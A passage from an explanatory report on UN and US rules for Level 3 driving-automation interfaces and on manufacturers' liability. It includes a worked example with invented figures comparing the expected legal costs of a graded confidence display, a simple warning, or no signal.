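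CLEPA, the association of European car suppliers, welcomed the regulation and says it contributed to it, so at least part of the industry supports a duty to tell drivers about limits and failures.

The rules have changed since 2024. In March 2026, the responsible task force was preparing a second series of amendments for the June session of the UN's vehicle-regulation forum, according to minutes listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It was also drafting supplements to the original version and the first series. The summaries of these drafts mention system limits, driver monitoring and hands-off driving, but no graded confidence value.

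UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. The introductory text reproduced by Lexploria describes rules for handing control back to the driver safely, including stopping the car if the driver does not respond. A film playing on one of the car's own screens must stop as soon as the car issues a takeover request. These requirements cover a clear change of control and do not require a graded confidence reading beforehand.

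In 2022, the UN forum adopted amendments that raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a further proposal to exempt systems approved under the UN's separate regulation for automated driving systems.

The US guidance is older and voluntary. Campbell, Brown and colleagues (2018) wrote *Human Factors Design Guidance for Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* for NHTSA to help developers design interfaces. It covers showing the current mode and status, transferring control, and helping drivers understand the system. The researchers present the conclusions as their own and not necessarily NHTSA's, so the document does not create a legal duty. A driver's lawyers could still use it to argue that manufacturers had long known how much drivers depend on clear information about the system's state.

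A manufacturer that follows the rules can also still be liable. A US jury can usually find that a company should have done more than the minimum. In the EU, a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective. Failing to tell the driver about a detected limit is therefore riskier than failing to show medium confidence.

### A comparison of expected liability

An example with invented figures shows how a manufacturer might compare its options. Suppose its cars will have 1,000 failures, each causing a crash with $1 million of harm unless the driver steps in. The company can fit a graded display, a simple warning or neither. The warning is a tone with the words "watch the road", given only when confidence is very low.

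| | Graded display | Simple warning | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with a low reading or warning beforehand | 600 | 500 | 0 |
| Share of these that end in a crash | 15% | 10% | – |
| Share of the other failures that end in a crash | 40% | 32% | 30% |
| Crashes after a low reading or warning | 90 | 50 | – |
| Other crashes | 160 | 160 | 300 |
| Manufacturer's average share of the harm after a low reading or warning | 10% | 10% | – |
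| Manufacturer's average share of the harm in other crashes | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| Expected liability | $89 million | $61 million | $90 million |

The figures are based on the assumptions that drivers with a graded display become less watchful when it shows high confidence, and that juries are harsher on a manufacturer whose display was reassuring than on one whose car gave no signal. The simple warning has the lowest estimated cost largely because of these assumptions.

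Crashes in which the display stayed high account for $80 million of the $89 million for the graded display. The deciding quantity is therefore the share of failures that the display misses. With *m* for that share, the expected liability in millions of dollars is

15 + 185*m*

If the display misses 40% of failures, as in the table, the liability is $89 million. It would fall to $52 million at 20%, less than for the simple warning in the table, and rise to $126 million at 60%. Halving the manufacturer's share for crashes after a low reading would save only $4.5 million.

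The manufacturer's expected liability is also almost the same whether it uses the graded display, which leads to 250 crashes, or shows nothing, which leads to 300. A company that considered only its legal costs would therefore have hardly any reason to prevent the 50 additional crashes.

The cars' logs could change that. Suppose the logs show that cars that displayed nothing had also calculated low confidence before 60% of the failures, and juries who see this raise the manufacturer's share in those crashes from 30% to 45%. The expected liability for showing nothing then rises from $90 million to $117 million, which makes it the most expensive of the three options.
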